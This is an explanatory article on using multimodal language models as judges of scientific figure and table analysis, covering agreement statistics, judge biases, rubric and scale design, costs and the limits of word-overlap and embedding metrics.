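# Using multimodal language models to judge scientific analysis: agreement with rule-based metrics and known failure modes

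## What it means for a model to judge scientific analysis

Researchers now often use one AI model to grade the work of another. A model prompted to grade or compare the outputs of other systems is called a *judge*. To judge scientific analysis, such as a paragraph interpreting a figure, a written reading of a table, or an image rendered from simulation data, it usually needs to be a *multimodal model*, a large language model that takes images as well as text as input. Deciding whether to trust a judge's scores involves several questions, which a real case helps to separate.

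Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANAGENT For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available multimodal model, a figure from a research paper. The figure plots a distribution of signal-to-noise ratios, which express in decibels how far a signal stands above the background noise. The model's one-paragraph analysis described a dominant peak near 8 dB and a second tail between 40 and 60 dB, attributed the lowest values to noise, and concluded that the data make a comprehensive benchmark for testing an inference model. The paragraph reads fluently, but Guo and colleagues faulted it for misreading numbers, shapes and trends in the plot, misinterpreting the key findings and lacking depth.

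For an automatic verdict, Guo and colleagues can compare the agent's paragraph with the original paper's passage about the figure, copied verbatim. Exact matching works well enough for multiple-choice tests, but it would fail nearly every paragraph an agent could write. "Most signals sit around 8 dB" and "the distribution peaks near 8 dB" make the same claim in different words, while changing 8 to 18 alters a single number and makes a true claim false. The paragraph also contains several claims, some of which may be true and others false. And because the location of the peak is a fact about the plot, comparing texts can't settle whether a claim about it is correct if the original passage never mentions it.

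Images raise the same difficulty. *An Evaluation-Centric Paradigm for Scientific Visualization Agents* (2025), a position paper, points out that quite different visualizations can reveal the same insight. In its worked example, an agent has to render a scanned bonsai as a tree with a brown pot, silver branches and golden leaves. A multimodal judge compares the result with a target image, and a script checks the settings inside the rendering software. The script makes the assessment more reliable, but someone has to write and maintain one for each task.

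An expert could grade the signal-to-noise paragraph well, but there are too many paragraphs to grade this way. AnaBench, the collection of problems from which the case comes, holds 63,178 instances, of which 7,319 form the test set. In their largest expert study, Guo and colleagues had three experts in each of six fields rate 600 analyses in total, half of which were the original authors' own passages. Three ratings for every test item would mean about 22,000 ratings for one agent, and the paper compares dozens of configurations. Even their model judge cost about $45 per 100 instances, so they ran it on a random 300 per agent; the full test set would have cost roughly $3,300 each time.

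### The vocabulary

An *analysis agent* is an AI system that interprets data, tables or figures, or produces visualizations from data, often over several steps with tools. Qwen3-VL-8B is the analysis agent when it writes the signal-to-noise paragraph. Anagent, Guo and colleagues' system, divides the same job among a planner, a retriever, a writer and a critic. The *reference* is the answer or image that graders treat as correct, here the authors' own passage about the plot. This passage is an imperfect substitute for the truth about the figure because authors write about their figures selectively.

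A *rubric* is the written criteria and scale the judge uses to grade. This one allows 0, 1 or 2 points for content accuracy, so a paragraph that describes the peak correctly but the tail incorrectly should get 1. The judge is also instructed to consider similarity of meaning and coverage of information, "NOT exact word matching". Being able to consider these is a judge's main advantage over a *rule-based metric*, which is a score computed by a fixed procedure such as counting shared words.

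In *pointwise* judging, the judge receives one output, such as the signal-to-noise paragraph, and grades it without comparing it to another. In *pairwise* judging, it receives two paragraphs about the same plot, written by different agents, and picks the better one.

*Reliability* is how consistently a judge repeats its scores, and *validity* is how closely those scores track real quality. A judge that gives the signal-to-noise paragraph 2 out of 2 for accuracy on every run is perfectly reliable, but its score is wrong every time because the paragraph's interpretation of the plot is incorrect.

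### The founding studies, 2023 and 2024

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made LLM judging a common method. The paper evaluated chatbots on text only. Human evaluation was slow and costly, and the researchers considered word-overlap scores ineffective for open-ended questions without a reference answer. They wrote 80 two-turn questions (MT-Bench), collected answers from six models, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 as judge agreed with these people on 85% of votes, while the people agreed with each other on 81%.

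The 85% became a much-repeated figure, and it needs some care. Two judges tossing coins would agree on half of such votes. With ties counted as a third possible verdict, GPT-4's agreement with the human graders was 66%, where random verdicts would give 33%. The usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Putting in 66% and 33% gives about 0.49. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, who tested 21 newer judges on the same votes and two other collections, arrive at nearly the same reading: "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They present the drop as the effect of correcting for chance. Much of it seems to come from the ties, however, because 85% agreement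 on evenly split two-way votes would give a kappa of 0.70. In any case the human graders fare no better. Their 63% agreement with one another, ties included, works out at about 0.45. The 2023 comparison therefore survives, in that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves, but nobody in the study agreed with anybody very closely.

Zheng and colleagues also named three biases that later work has kept returning to: favouring answers in a certain position in the prompt, longer answers, and the judge's own answers. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 favoured their own answers more than people did, but the differences were small and the data limited, so Zheng and colleagues did not conclude that this last bias existed.

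They also found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics problem it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the answer it was judging misled it. On ten problems, each judged with its two answers in both orders, GPT-4 passed an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgments. When it first solved each problem alone and then received its own solution as a reference, the failures dropped to 3. The test was small, but it is a reason to give a judge of scientific work a reference even when the judge could in principle do without one.

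The choice between pointwise and pairwise judging also comes from this paper. Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. The 20 agent configurations that Guo and colleagues judged would need 190 pairwise comparisons for each figure, but only 20 pointwise scores. However, pointwise scores can miss subtle differences between two answers and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

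Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the test to images in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. They took 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction from 14 datasets, including charts, infographics and mathematics problems, and had six multimodal models produce about 17,000 responses. Judges scored single responses from 1 to 5, compared pairs, or ranked whole batches, and six of the paper's authors supplied the human verdicts. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, agreed most with the human verdicts overall. Its scores had a correlation of 0.490 with human scores, and in pairwise comparison it matched the human choice 63.6% of the time with ties allowed and 77.3% without them.

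The paper's main claim is that models agree with people more closely when comparing responses than when scoring them. The correlation of 0.490 and accuracy of 77.3% can't establish this on their own because they are on different scales. Better evidence comes from a second exercise, in which human annotators said whether they agreed with the model's judgments. They agreed with 79.3% of GPT-4V's pairwise comparisons and 69.9% of its scores. For charts, the material closest to the signal-to-noise case, the figures were 79.6% and 67.6%. The advantage of comparison therefore seems real, but at about ten percentage points it is smaller than the abstract suggests. These results are also for responses to instructions about images, many of them everyday photographs, and judging a scientific interpretation is a quite different task.

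Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, and later sections give current results. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) credits the 2024 benchmark with the first step in measuring multimodal judges and lists four successors, but argues that the field has yet to critically examine how reliable these judges are.

### Three questions to ask of any judge

Consistency is the easiest property of a model judge to check, since it takes only several runs of the same prompt on the same paragraph. Chen and colleagues did six runs in 2024 and called a verdict consistent when more than half of them agreed. GPT-4V met this lenient standard on 67.5% of pairwise comparisons and 61.1% of scores. Consistency depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. Earlier tests cited by Norman and colleagues found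 that models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature can therefore make judgments considerably more repeatable without making them any better.

Norman and colleagues call repeat reliability necessary but insufficient, and give the extreme example of a judge that always prefers the first of two answers, which would repeat itself perfectly. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash show a milder form of this problem. Both had repeat reliability above 0.95, but when the researchers presented each pair of answers in both orders, the share of wins going to one position differed from one half by 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Qwen 3 8B as the judge, one position therefore won about 69% of the time.

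Agreement between the judge and other measures is reassuring only to the extent that their errors are independent. In the signal-to-noise case they are not entirely independent, because the word-overlap metrics and the judge both compare the paragraph with the authors' passage. Suppose an agent correctly described a small bump in the plot that the authors had ignored. The description would not raise its word-overlap score. The judge might well mark it down too, because its prompt has it check for hallucinated information that the passage never covers, and the exception for reasonable inferences applies only to those tied to what the passage covers. The two measures would then agree even though both were wrong about the figure.

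Agreement with human votes has a related weakness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple predictors reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes using only the surface form of the answers, without considering the quality of their content. A judge could therefore reach a respectable agreement rate on such a collection largely by responding to form.

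*Is it right?* This is the question of validity, and it calls for a different experiment: change the very thing that the judge is supposed to measure, and see whether the verdict moves. The 2026 team did this for scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. They made harmless edits, such as reordering clauses, which should leave the verdict alone, and small edits of substance, which should change it. Human annotators decided which way each edit of substance pushed the claim, so that no model was marking its own homework. The team then computed two probabilities for each judge:

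- S, the probability that the verdict stays the same after a harmless edit;
- R, the probability that the verdict changes after an edit of substance.

Neither S nor R constrains the other. A judge that always returns the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge that reverses itself after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both are useless, but both would average 0.5, so the team reports the two numbers separately. When a judge gives graded scores, moving the cut between "acceptable" and "overclaimed" can also raise one number and lower the other. To keep the comparison fair, the team compared judges at cuts where S was at least 0.90. Across seven judges, S was then 0.945 and R was only 0.319, meaning that about two in three changes of substance left the verdict unchanged. R is not a fixed property of these models, since a looser cut would catch more of these changes and raise more false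 alarms, but the result shows that a judge with steady verdicts can still miss most changes of substance.

All seven judges responded more often when a claim grew in scope, say from one river basin to all basins, than when it grew in strength, say from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves", with an average difference in R of 0.121. The experiment used written claims without figures, but the weakness also matters for figure analysis, where a fluent model can easily overstate what a plot supports. The signal-to-noise paragraph ends with this kind of overstatement when it calls its benchmark "comprehensive".

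A judge can also consistently measure something other than what a study intends to measure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a case involving several cooperating agents. The study it examines set out to count falsehoods that agents asserted, but the judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report that a teammate had made a mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring, so a stronger model would not have helped. The error biased the result because such reports were more common under one of the conditions being compared. A judge could make the same error with a paragraph on the signal-to-noise plot that mentions a tempting misreading of the tail in order to reject it.

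## Choosing the dimensions, the scale and what the judge sees

What a judge measures depends on its instructions and the material it is given. Guo and colleagues print their judge's full prompt, so readers can trace a grade from the wording of a question to the percentage in the results.

### Anagent's prompt

The prompt gives the judge the role of an expert evaluator of table or figure analysis. It then presents the authors' passage, under the heading "Ground-truth Analysis", followed by the agent's paragraph. The judge considers five questions, writes out its reasoning and grades each dimension 0, 1 or 2.

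| Dimension | What the judge checks | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content accuracy | Values, trends and findings in the table or figure, "without distortion or omission" | Mostly inaccurate | Partially accurate | Fully accurate |
| Analytical completeness | Interpretations and conclusions that the table or figure implies | Most key analyses missing | Some missing | All present |
| Format correctness | Structure, typing errors and formatting, against the task's requirements | Many errors | Some errors | No errors |
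| Clarity and coherence | Structure, logic and quality of the scientific writing | Poorly written | Moderately clear | Clear and coherent |
| Reliability and faithfulness | Information that the authors' passage never covers | Mostly hallucinated | Partially hallucinated | Fully reasonable |

The judge is also instructed to rate overall quality, but the answer form has no space for that rating. The paper's overall score is the unweighted average of the five grades, as a percentage of the maximum.

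Some of these dimensions overlap. An agent that invents a value can lose a point for accuracy and another for faithfulness. A missing trend can count against both accuracy and completeness, because the accuracy question covers omissions too.

Most of the dimension names in the paper also differ from those in the judge's prompt. The main text and the table of expert ratings both list analysis consistency, query-analysis alignment, knowledge utilization, format correctness and grounding accuracy, but only format correctness matches the prompt exactly. Consistency and grounding seem close enough to accuracy and faithfulness, and alignment may correspond to completeness. That leaves knowledge utilization paired with clarity and coherence, although using domain knowledge well and writing clearly are different skills. For knowledge utilization scores, the prompt is therefore a better guide than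 the label to what the judge probably graded.

The printed template has slots for the authors' text, the agent's text and a word saying whether the item is a table or a figure. It has no slot for the figure itself or for the task's requirements, which the judge needs to answer the format question. Researchers can attach an image to a request separately from the text, so the judge may well have received the plot, but the template doesn't show whether it did or how much it relied on the image. Whether the judge saw the plot matters most for rating accuracy. Without the plot, a judge can check "a dominant peak near 8 dB" only against the authors' text, and if that text doesn't give the peak's position, the judge can't check the number.

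Anagent's critic, the component that reviews a draft and suggests improvements, uses the same five questions as the judge. Its prompt contains the task, the context and the draft but not the authors' passage, even though the faithfulness question refers to it. An agent that follows the critic's advice is revising towards the rubric the judge will later use to grade it, which may explain some of its gain in the judge's score.

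### From five grades to one score

Suppose the judge gives a paragraph 1 for accuracy, 0 for completeness, 2 for format, 2 for clarity and 1 for faithfulness. The total is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and four of those six points come from format and clarity. Yet by the rubric's definitions, the paragraph omits most of the key analyses, and part of what it includes is inaccurate or invented.

A paragraph with grades of 2, 2, 0, 0 and 2 also scores 60%. It is accurate, complete and faithful, but badly written and has many formatting errors. Most scientists would much rather have this one, since an editor could repair it in a few minutes. Of the 243 possible combinations of grades, 45 average to 60%, so a reader can't tell much from the overall score about what is wrong with a paragraph.

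Presentation grades can also stay high when the substance gets worse. In *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation*, Manoj, Vijayakrishna and colleagues (2026) evaluated a business-analytics agent they had built at Rakuten. When they removed the component that interprets query results, the judge's overall quality score fell from 4.52 to 3.38 out of 5, but the score for language quality fell only from 4.94 to 4.80.

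The obvious remedy is to weight the dimensions. The table below shows the two paragraphs scored under several schemes. The weighted version gives accuracy and completeness 30% each, faithfulness 20%, and format and clarity 10% each.

| Scheme | Grades 1, 0, 2, 2, 1 | Grades 2, 2, 0, 0, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 60% | 60% |
| Weighted average | 45% | 80% |
| Accuracy, completeness and faithfulness only | 33% | 100% |
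| Plain average with a minimum accuracy grade of 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Plain average with a minimum accuracy grade of 2 | Fails | 60% |

A minimum grade is stricter than a weight because good writing cannot compensate for falling below it. On a three-level scale, however, it is coarse. A minimum of 1 lets the first paragraph through, while a minimum of 2 also rejects a paragraph with a single misread value. An accuracy minimum also doesn't address the first paragraph's worst fault, incompleteness, which would need a separate minimum.

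Guo and colleagues publish the five dimension scores for 20 configurations of agents and models, so anyone can recompute the averages. Leaving out format and clarity lowers every overall score by between 6 and 10 percentage points but hardly affects the ranking. Only 4 of the 190 pairs of configurations change order, and in each case the two were less than a point apart. The reported improvements change more. The largest gain in the judge's score, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B after two kinds of training, rises from 29% to 42%, because the untrained model's content grades were so low. For Anagent, the plain average is therefore tolerable for ranking systems but misleading about how good their analyses are.

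### Judging images in two other benchmarks

*SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents that produce images from scientific data. Its judge receives a task description, a reference image, the agent's image and a list of criteria that experts wrote for that task, and scores the agent's image from 0 to 10 on each criterion. For the bonsai in *An Evaluation-Centric Paradigm for Scientific Visualization Agents*, such a list has one criterion for the overall goal and one for the colour of each part of the tree.

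Comparison with a reference image is fair only if there is essentially one right picture. To ensure this, Ai and colleagues have experts specify the rendering method, the camera viewpoint, the colours and sometimes the lighting. Visualization researchers then carry out the task independently and look for places where a competent person could reasonably arrive at something different. If they find any, they tighten the instructions or drop the task. The resulting 108 cases can be scored more cleanly, but Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they exclude open-ended exploration, where several quite different images would be acceptable.

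Joseph, Husain and colleagues (2025) make the opposite assumption in *ASTROVISBENCH*, whose 432 visualization tasks come from astronomy notebooks. They accept that a correct figure can differ from the reference in its symbols, colours or axis ranges, so their judge sees more: the request, both plots and the code behind each. It assigns one of three labels and explains its choice. Joseph and colleagues developed the labels with five professional astronomers over six hours of group discussion.

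In the *AstroVisBench* prompt, "No Error" means that the plot conveys the same key information as the reference. "Minor Error" means that small changes to the code, or a clearer request, would fix the plot. "Major Error" means that the plot conveys very different information. In one example, the request was to show a point spread function (the shape into which a telescope blurs a point of light) so that faint sources stand out. The generated code used a different colour map from the reference and extended the brightness range to 1 instead of 0.2. The judge's output said that the plot had the same basic structure as the reference but that its faint features were harder to see, and described the faults as fixable.

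These labels can overlap because one depends on how easy the error is to fix and another on what the reader would conclude. A wrong sign or unit, for example, may take only one line of code to fix and still give the reader a very different result. Ease of repair is a sensible standard for a coding assistant whose user can ask for another attempt, but a rubric for figures intended for a paper should say that the effect on the reader's conclusions takes priority.

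| Judge's designers | What the judge compares the output with | Criteria | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | The authors' passage | The same five for every item | 0 to 2 |
| Ai and colleagues | A reference image | A separate list for each task | 0 to 10 |
| Joseph and colleagues | A reference plot and its code | The same error definitions for every plot | Three labels |
| Manoj and colleagues | The raw results of the data query | The same five for every response | 1 to 5 |

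### Reference or none

Scoring without a reference saves the work of producing one, but the scores tend to be unstable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and at least one rating in five differed from the response's most frequent score. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale and often tied, so a small change in score could change which of two responses ranked higher. These results don't show how much a reference would help. The small mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues is more direct evidence, because the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it was given a solution.

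A reference text can lead the judge to penalize correct findings, and Anagent's faithfulness dimension is a clear example. If an otherwise perfect paragraph mentions the small bump that the authors ignored, and the judge counts that sentence as hallucinated, faithfulness drops from 2 to 1 and the overall score from 100% to 90%. The new insight can't make up for this by raising completeness, which is already at its maximum. Developers who select or train agents on this score would therefore encourage them to leave out correct findings that the authors did not mention.

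A completeness score can also be too low. Guo and colleagues classify the authors' passages by whether they rely only on the table or figure, on other parts of the same paper, on other papers, or on both. A passage that relies on other papers may include conclusions that nobody could reach from the plot alone. An agent that read the plot perfectly but missed the other sources would then lose points for completeness, and its score would look like a failure to interpret the figure.

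Manoj and colleagues avoid much of this by having the judge check factual claims against the raw query results. A correct but unexpected finding can pass because the evidence for it is in the data. Their paper evaluates the company's own product on business questions, so it is weak evidence that the method works for science. But the design is easy to apply to tables, which fit into a prompt as text. For figures, it requires the numbers behind the plot, which may not be available.

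When the judge has only the authors' passage to check claims against, it could at least separate claims that contradict the passage from claims the passage doesn't address. A contradiction usually means the claim is wrong, though occasionally the authors are wrong instead. A claim the passage doesn't address may be right or wrong, so a person or another check has to compare it with the figure.

### Generic or task-specific criteria

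Anagent's five questions apply equally to a table of laser parameters and a plot of a drone's altitude, so nobody has to write a new rubric for each of the collection's 63,178 items. But "all key analyses present" leaves the judge to decide which analyses are key. The authors' passage helps, but its sentences aren't ranked by importance.

Ai and colleagues found that their judge matched human experts best when the criteria were explicit and visible in the image, such as whether a structure had the right colour or opacity. Disagreements were more likely over overall quality, or where the judge had to combine several pieces of visual evidence. This is only limited support for using specific criteria, because questions about colour are also easier, and Ai and colleagues did not compare vague and precise wordings of the same criterion.

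The rubrics in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive domains, follow four useful rules. Each criterion should be clear, test exactly one thing, allow the judge to decide whether the response meets it (with partial credit), and not depend on the score for any other criterion. The rubrics also include negative criteria for things that a response should not contain. For the signal-to-noise plot, such a rubric might have separate criteria for the position of the main peak, the range of the second tail and the explanation of the lowest values. A negative criterion could penalize the unsupported claim that the data make a "comprehensive" benchmark. The agent would then lose one identifiable point for misreading the tail, whereas under Anagent's rubric the same error might affect the scores for accuracy, completeness and faithfulness together.

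People and models may also use the levels of a graded criterion differently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave judges 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human labels. On a collection of English learners' essays, three inexpensive LLM judges matched the human label 14% to 30% of the time, while individual human raters matched the average of their colleagues 51% of the time. On six of the seven collections with graded levels, all three judges scored lower on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated conventions among the human raters could produce this pattern.

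Yes-or-no checklists leave less room for such conventions. The same judges were right 70% to 80% of the time on the two collections that used checklists, which covered chemistry answers and health advice. The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because guessing succeeds more often with only two answers. Still, there is little reason to ask for a grade when a figure either plainly shows a fact or doesn't.

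Specific criteria still take effort to write, and a judge that follows a checklist may miss an important error that nobody thought to list. A reasonable compromise is to draft a short list of claims from each reference passage, have an expert check a sample of the lists, and keep one general question about serious errors elsewhere in the paragraph.

### A coarse or a fine scale

A finer scale provides more information only if the judge uses the extra levels consistently. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared grading scales across six benchmarks and several judge models. Agreement between the models and the human consensus was highest on a scale of 0 to 5 and lowest on 0 to 10. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is higher when raters give the same values and not just the same order, and with the average size of the error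 relative to the scale. The ranking of the scales stayed the same when they varied the temperature for representative models.

This is a reason to be cautious about the 0-to-10 scores in SciVisAgentBench, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The benchmarks in the scale experiment differed considerably, so the pooled result may not hold for every task. It may also be easier to score a narrow visual criterion on an eleven-point scale than the general quality of an answer. The result is less relevant to Anagent's 0-to-2 grades.

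Even on a fine scale, the same score can mean different things from different judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The harshest model's average was 219 points below the most lenient model's. Their correlations with the human scores were still similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference in severity doesn't affect correlation. One model could therefore give 700 to an essay that another gives 500. Written definitions for each level, such as those in Anagent's prompt, may narrow these gaps but may not close them.

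Five dimensions graded 0 to 2 allow only 11 possible totals, in steps of ten percentage points. This is crude for choosing between two drafts of the same paragraph, but the steps matter much less in an average over 300 paragraphs. In the worst case, where half the paragraphs get 0 and half get 2, the standard error of a dimension's average is 50/√300, or about 2.9 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from differences between paragraphs, which a finer scale would not remove.

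A 0 to 5 scale with a written definition of each level has the best direct support for judging graded qualities such as completeness. Two or three levels are enough for single facts.

### One call or several

Anagent's judge writes one piece of reasoning and then gives all five grades in the same response. Language models produce text in order, so the reasoning can influence every grade, and each grade can influence the ones after it. The likely result is known in research on human raters as the *halo effect*, in which a general impression of the work affects the scores for its separate qualities. For example, a fluent paragraph might receive a higher accuracy grade than its content deserves.

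Halo is hard to measure because good essays really tend to be good in several ways at once. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that accounts for the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of each of the exam's five competencies. If a judge assesses each competency separately, the remaining differences between expected and actual scores should be roughly uncorrelated across competencies. Their average correlation across the 12 judges was 0.26, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

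Sunkavalli then had six of the cheaper models score each competency in a separate call. The correlation fell in five of the six models, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This is the most direct test of the question, although it was an exploratory addition to a preregistered study and used essays without figures. It also doesn't settle whether models show more halo than people. The first comparison suggested they might, but when Sunkavalli analysed human and model scores for the same essays together, no model showed more halo than the human rater who showed more of it.

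Reducing the halo effect doesn't necessarily make scores more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three LLM judges with one criterion per call and with the whole rubric in one call. The choice changed some of the numbers but not the study's main conclusions. Those conclusions concern how LLM judges compare with a cheaper kind of model, so this is only indirect evidence that separate calls do little for accuracy, but it is compatible with Sunkavalli's result. If a judge misunderstands a criterion or is too severe, asking about that criterion alone won't correct the error, even if the other criteria influence the score less.

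Separate calls are therefore most worthwhile when the dimensions will be read individually, for instance to claim that an agent has improved in accuracy but not in clarity. If only the average matters, a single call is probably adequate. Anagent's judge did distinguish between some dimensions, giving the untrained models 25% to 32% for completeness but 64% to 70% for clarity. However, these are averages over many paragraphs, so they can't rule out a halo effect within individual ones.

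A cheaper option is to use two calls, one for content and one for presentation. The judge would then at least assess accuracy and fluency in separate responses. A program could do some of the formatting checks instead, such as whether a cross-reference points to an existing figure.

### What judging costs

Judging 300 paragraphs for each of 20 configurations would cost about $2,700 at Guo and colleagues' rate of about $45 per 100 instances. That is 45 cents per paragraph, or 9 cents per grade, using GPT-4.1-mini, which seems high for the judge alone. Manoj and colleagues report that the larger GPT-4.1 costs $2 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at that price, 45 cents would pay for 225,000 tokens, and two paragraphs and a page of instructions need only a small fraction of that. Guo and colleagues' rate may therefore include other expenses, such as running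 the agents, in which case $2,700 is an upper estimate for the judging.

The comparison with Rao and Callison-Burch supports the same conclusion. Their three LLM judges produced 5,003 verdicts, each in a separate call, for between about $1.80 and $20.50 in total, or less than half a cent per verdict. Their texts had no images and their models were inexpensive, so a multimodal judge would cost more, but probably not twenty times more for material of similar length.

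They also tested *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. One of these, Jev, judged the whole set for about six cents and was significantly less accurate than the LLM judges in only 4 of 27 comparisons. A decision model could do a cheap first pass over text criteria, but the lack of explanations makes a misread rubric harder to spot.

Splitting the rubric into five calls would raise Anagent's bill to $13,500 if each call cost as much as the current single call. The real increase should be much smaller, because each call would produce only one grade and a shorter explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that cost rose far less than the number of requests. A team with a fixed budget could test the single call and the five separate calls on a few dozen paragraphs that experts have already graded, and pay for separate calls only if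 they bring the dimension scores closer to the experts' grades.

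## Rule-based metrics and what each one measures

A rule-based metric costs almost nothing to run and returns the same score every time. Guo and colleagues could therefore use six of them on their whole test set, while the judge graded only a sample. All six compare the agent's text, y, with the authors' passage, y*, and none uses the table or figure.

### Counting shared words

*Word overlap* is the number of different words that the two texts share, divided by the number of different words in both texts together:

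Word overlap = |W(y*) ∩ W(y)| / |W(y*) ∪ W(y)|,

where W(·) is the set of words in a text. This measure, also known as Jaccard similarity, ignores word order and repetition.

*ROUGE-L* takes order into account. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Guo and colleagues divide its length by the length of the longer text:

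ROUGE-L = LCS(y*, y) / max(|y*|, |y|).

Most implementations instead combine two fractions, LCS/|y| and LCS/|y*|, in a harmonic mean. Anagent divides by the length of the longer text, which gives the lower of the two fractions, so its version is stricter when the lengths differ. A 20-word sentence copied from a 100-word passage scores 0.20 on Anagent's version and 0.33 on the usual one. Anagent's ROUGE-L scores are therefore not directly comparable with those from other papers.

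*BLEU*, which comes from machine translation, looks for matching word sequences:

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ).

Here pₙ is the share of the agent's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and wₙ is the weight given to that length. BLEU usually uses lengths of one to four words with equal weights, so it is the geometric mean of four shares, multiplied by BP, a brevity penalty that lowers the score of texts shorter than the reference. If any share is zero, the score is zero unless the software adds a small correction.

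*METEOR* matches single words, and accepts synonyms and paraphrases as well as exact matches:

METEOR = F · (1 − PEN).

F is the harmonic mean of the share of words in the agent's text that match the reference and the share of words in the reference that are matched. The penalty PEN grows as the matched words split into more separate runs, called chunks. Guo and colleagues describe PEN only in words, but the usual formula is 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³.

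An example shows what these formulas reward. Suppose a paper contains the sentence "Model A outperforms B by 3.2 points at low noise." One agent writes, "Model B outperforms A by 3.2 points at low noise", which reverses the finding. Another writes, "With little noise the first system leads by about three points", which is correct.

The reversed sentence contains the same ten words as the reference, so its word overlap is 1.0. For ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence includes "Model", the six words from "by" to "noise", and only one of "A", "outperforms" and "B", because the swap reverses their order. That makes 8 words out of 10, or 0.8.

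The paraphrase has 11 words, three of which ("by", "points" and "noise") are also in the reference. Together, the two sentences have 10 + 11 − 3 = 18 different words, so word overlap is 3/18, or about 0.17. "Noise" comes last in the reference but before the other two words in the paraphrase, so the longest common subsequence is "by" and "points". ROUGE-L is 2/11, or about 0.18.

BLEU and METEOR also score the reversed sentence above the paraphrase. For the reversed sentence, the four BLEU shares are 10/10, 5/9, 4/8 and 3/7, with a geometric mean of 0.59. The paraphrase shares no two-word sequence with the reference, so it scores 0. In METEOR, the reversed sentence matches all ten words in five chunks, so the penalty is only 0.06 and the score is 0.94. The paraphrase has three exact matches in three chunks and scores 0.14. Counting "leads" as a synonym of "outperforms" would raise that to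 0.19.

| Metric | Reversed finding | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| BLEU | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| METEOR | 0.94 | 0.14 |

The example is artificial, but other researchers have found the same problem in scientific text. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in papers, rejected word-set overlap because it misses changes in word order that alter the meaning, and gives a very similar example about two algorithms. It instead uses a metric that counts the word edits needed to turn one text into the other. This works for checking whether a model has located the right passage, but the reversed sentence would still score 0.8, because it differs by only two edits in ten words. In case studies by *MindCopilot* (2026), which examines how people and language models write together, ROUGE-L and BLEU barely distinguished a "competitive" result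 from a "state-of-the-art" one. An agent could therefore overstate a finding this way and its score would barely drop.

One of Anagent's failure cases resembles the paraphrase. The agent analysed a table of how often a procedure failed to finish for various solution concepts from game theory. It reported that the Shapley value had the highest total rate, at 1.93%, followed by the Banzhaf value at 1.89%. Both numbers match the table, yet the whole analysis averaged only 11.28% across the six metrics. Guo and colleagues class it as a failure of domain knowledge, so the low score may be deserved. But a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the agent misread the table, misinterpreted it or chose different words from the table's authors.

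### Comparing embeddings

The other two text metrics are meant to recognize a paraphrase. They use *embeddings*, lists of numbers with which a trained model represents text so that similar meanings get similar numbers. *Cosine similarity* compares one embedding of each whole text:

Cosine = e(y*) · e(y) / (‖e(y*)‖ ‖e(y)‖).

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula in the Anagent paper specifies only "a sentence embedding function", and different embedding models would give different scores.

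The *SciBERT score* works word by word, or more exactly token by token, with a language model trained on scientific papers. For each token in the agent's text, it finds the most similar token in the reference. The average of these similarities is the precision, P. The same calculation in the other direction gives the recall, R, and the score is their harmonic mean:

SciBERT score = 2PR / (P + R).

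Both metrics depend on a trained model, but they are still fixed procedures. They have no prompt or rubric, and with the same model and the same two texts they give the same score.

Embeddings are often said to miss reversed findings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two long sentences about research grants that differ by only two words. Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 after one was negated. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) offers the explanation that this kind of similarity mainly reflects topic, which a sentence shares with its negation.

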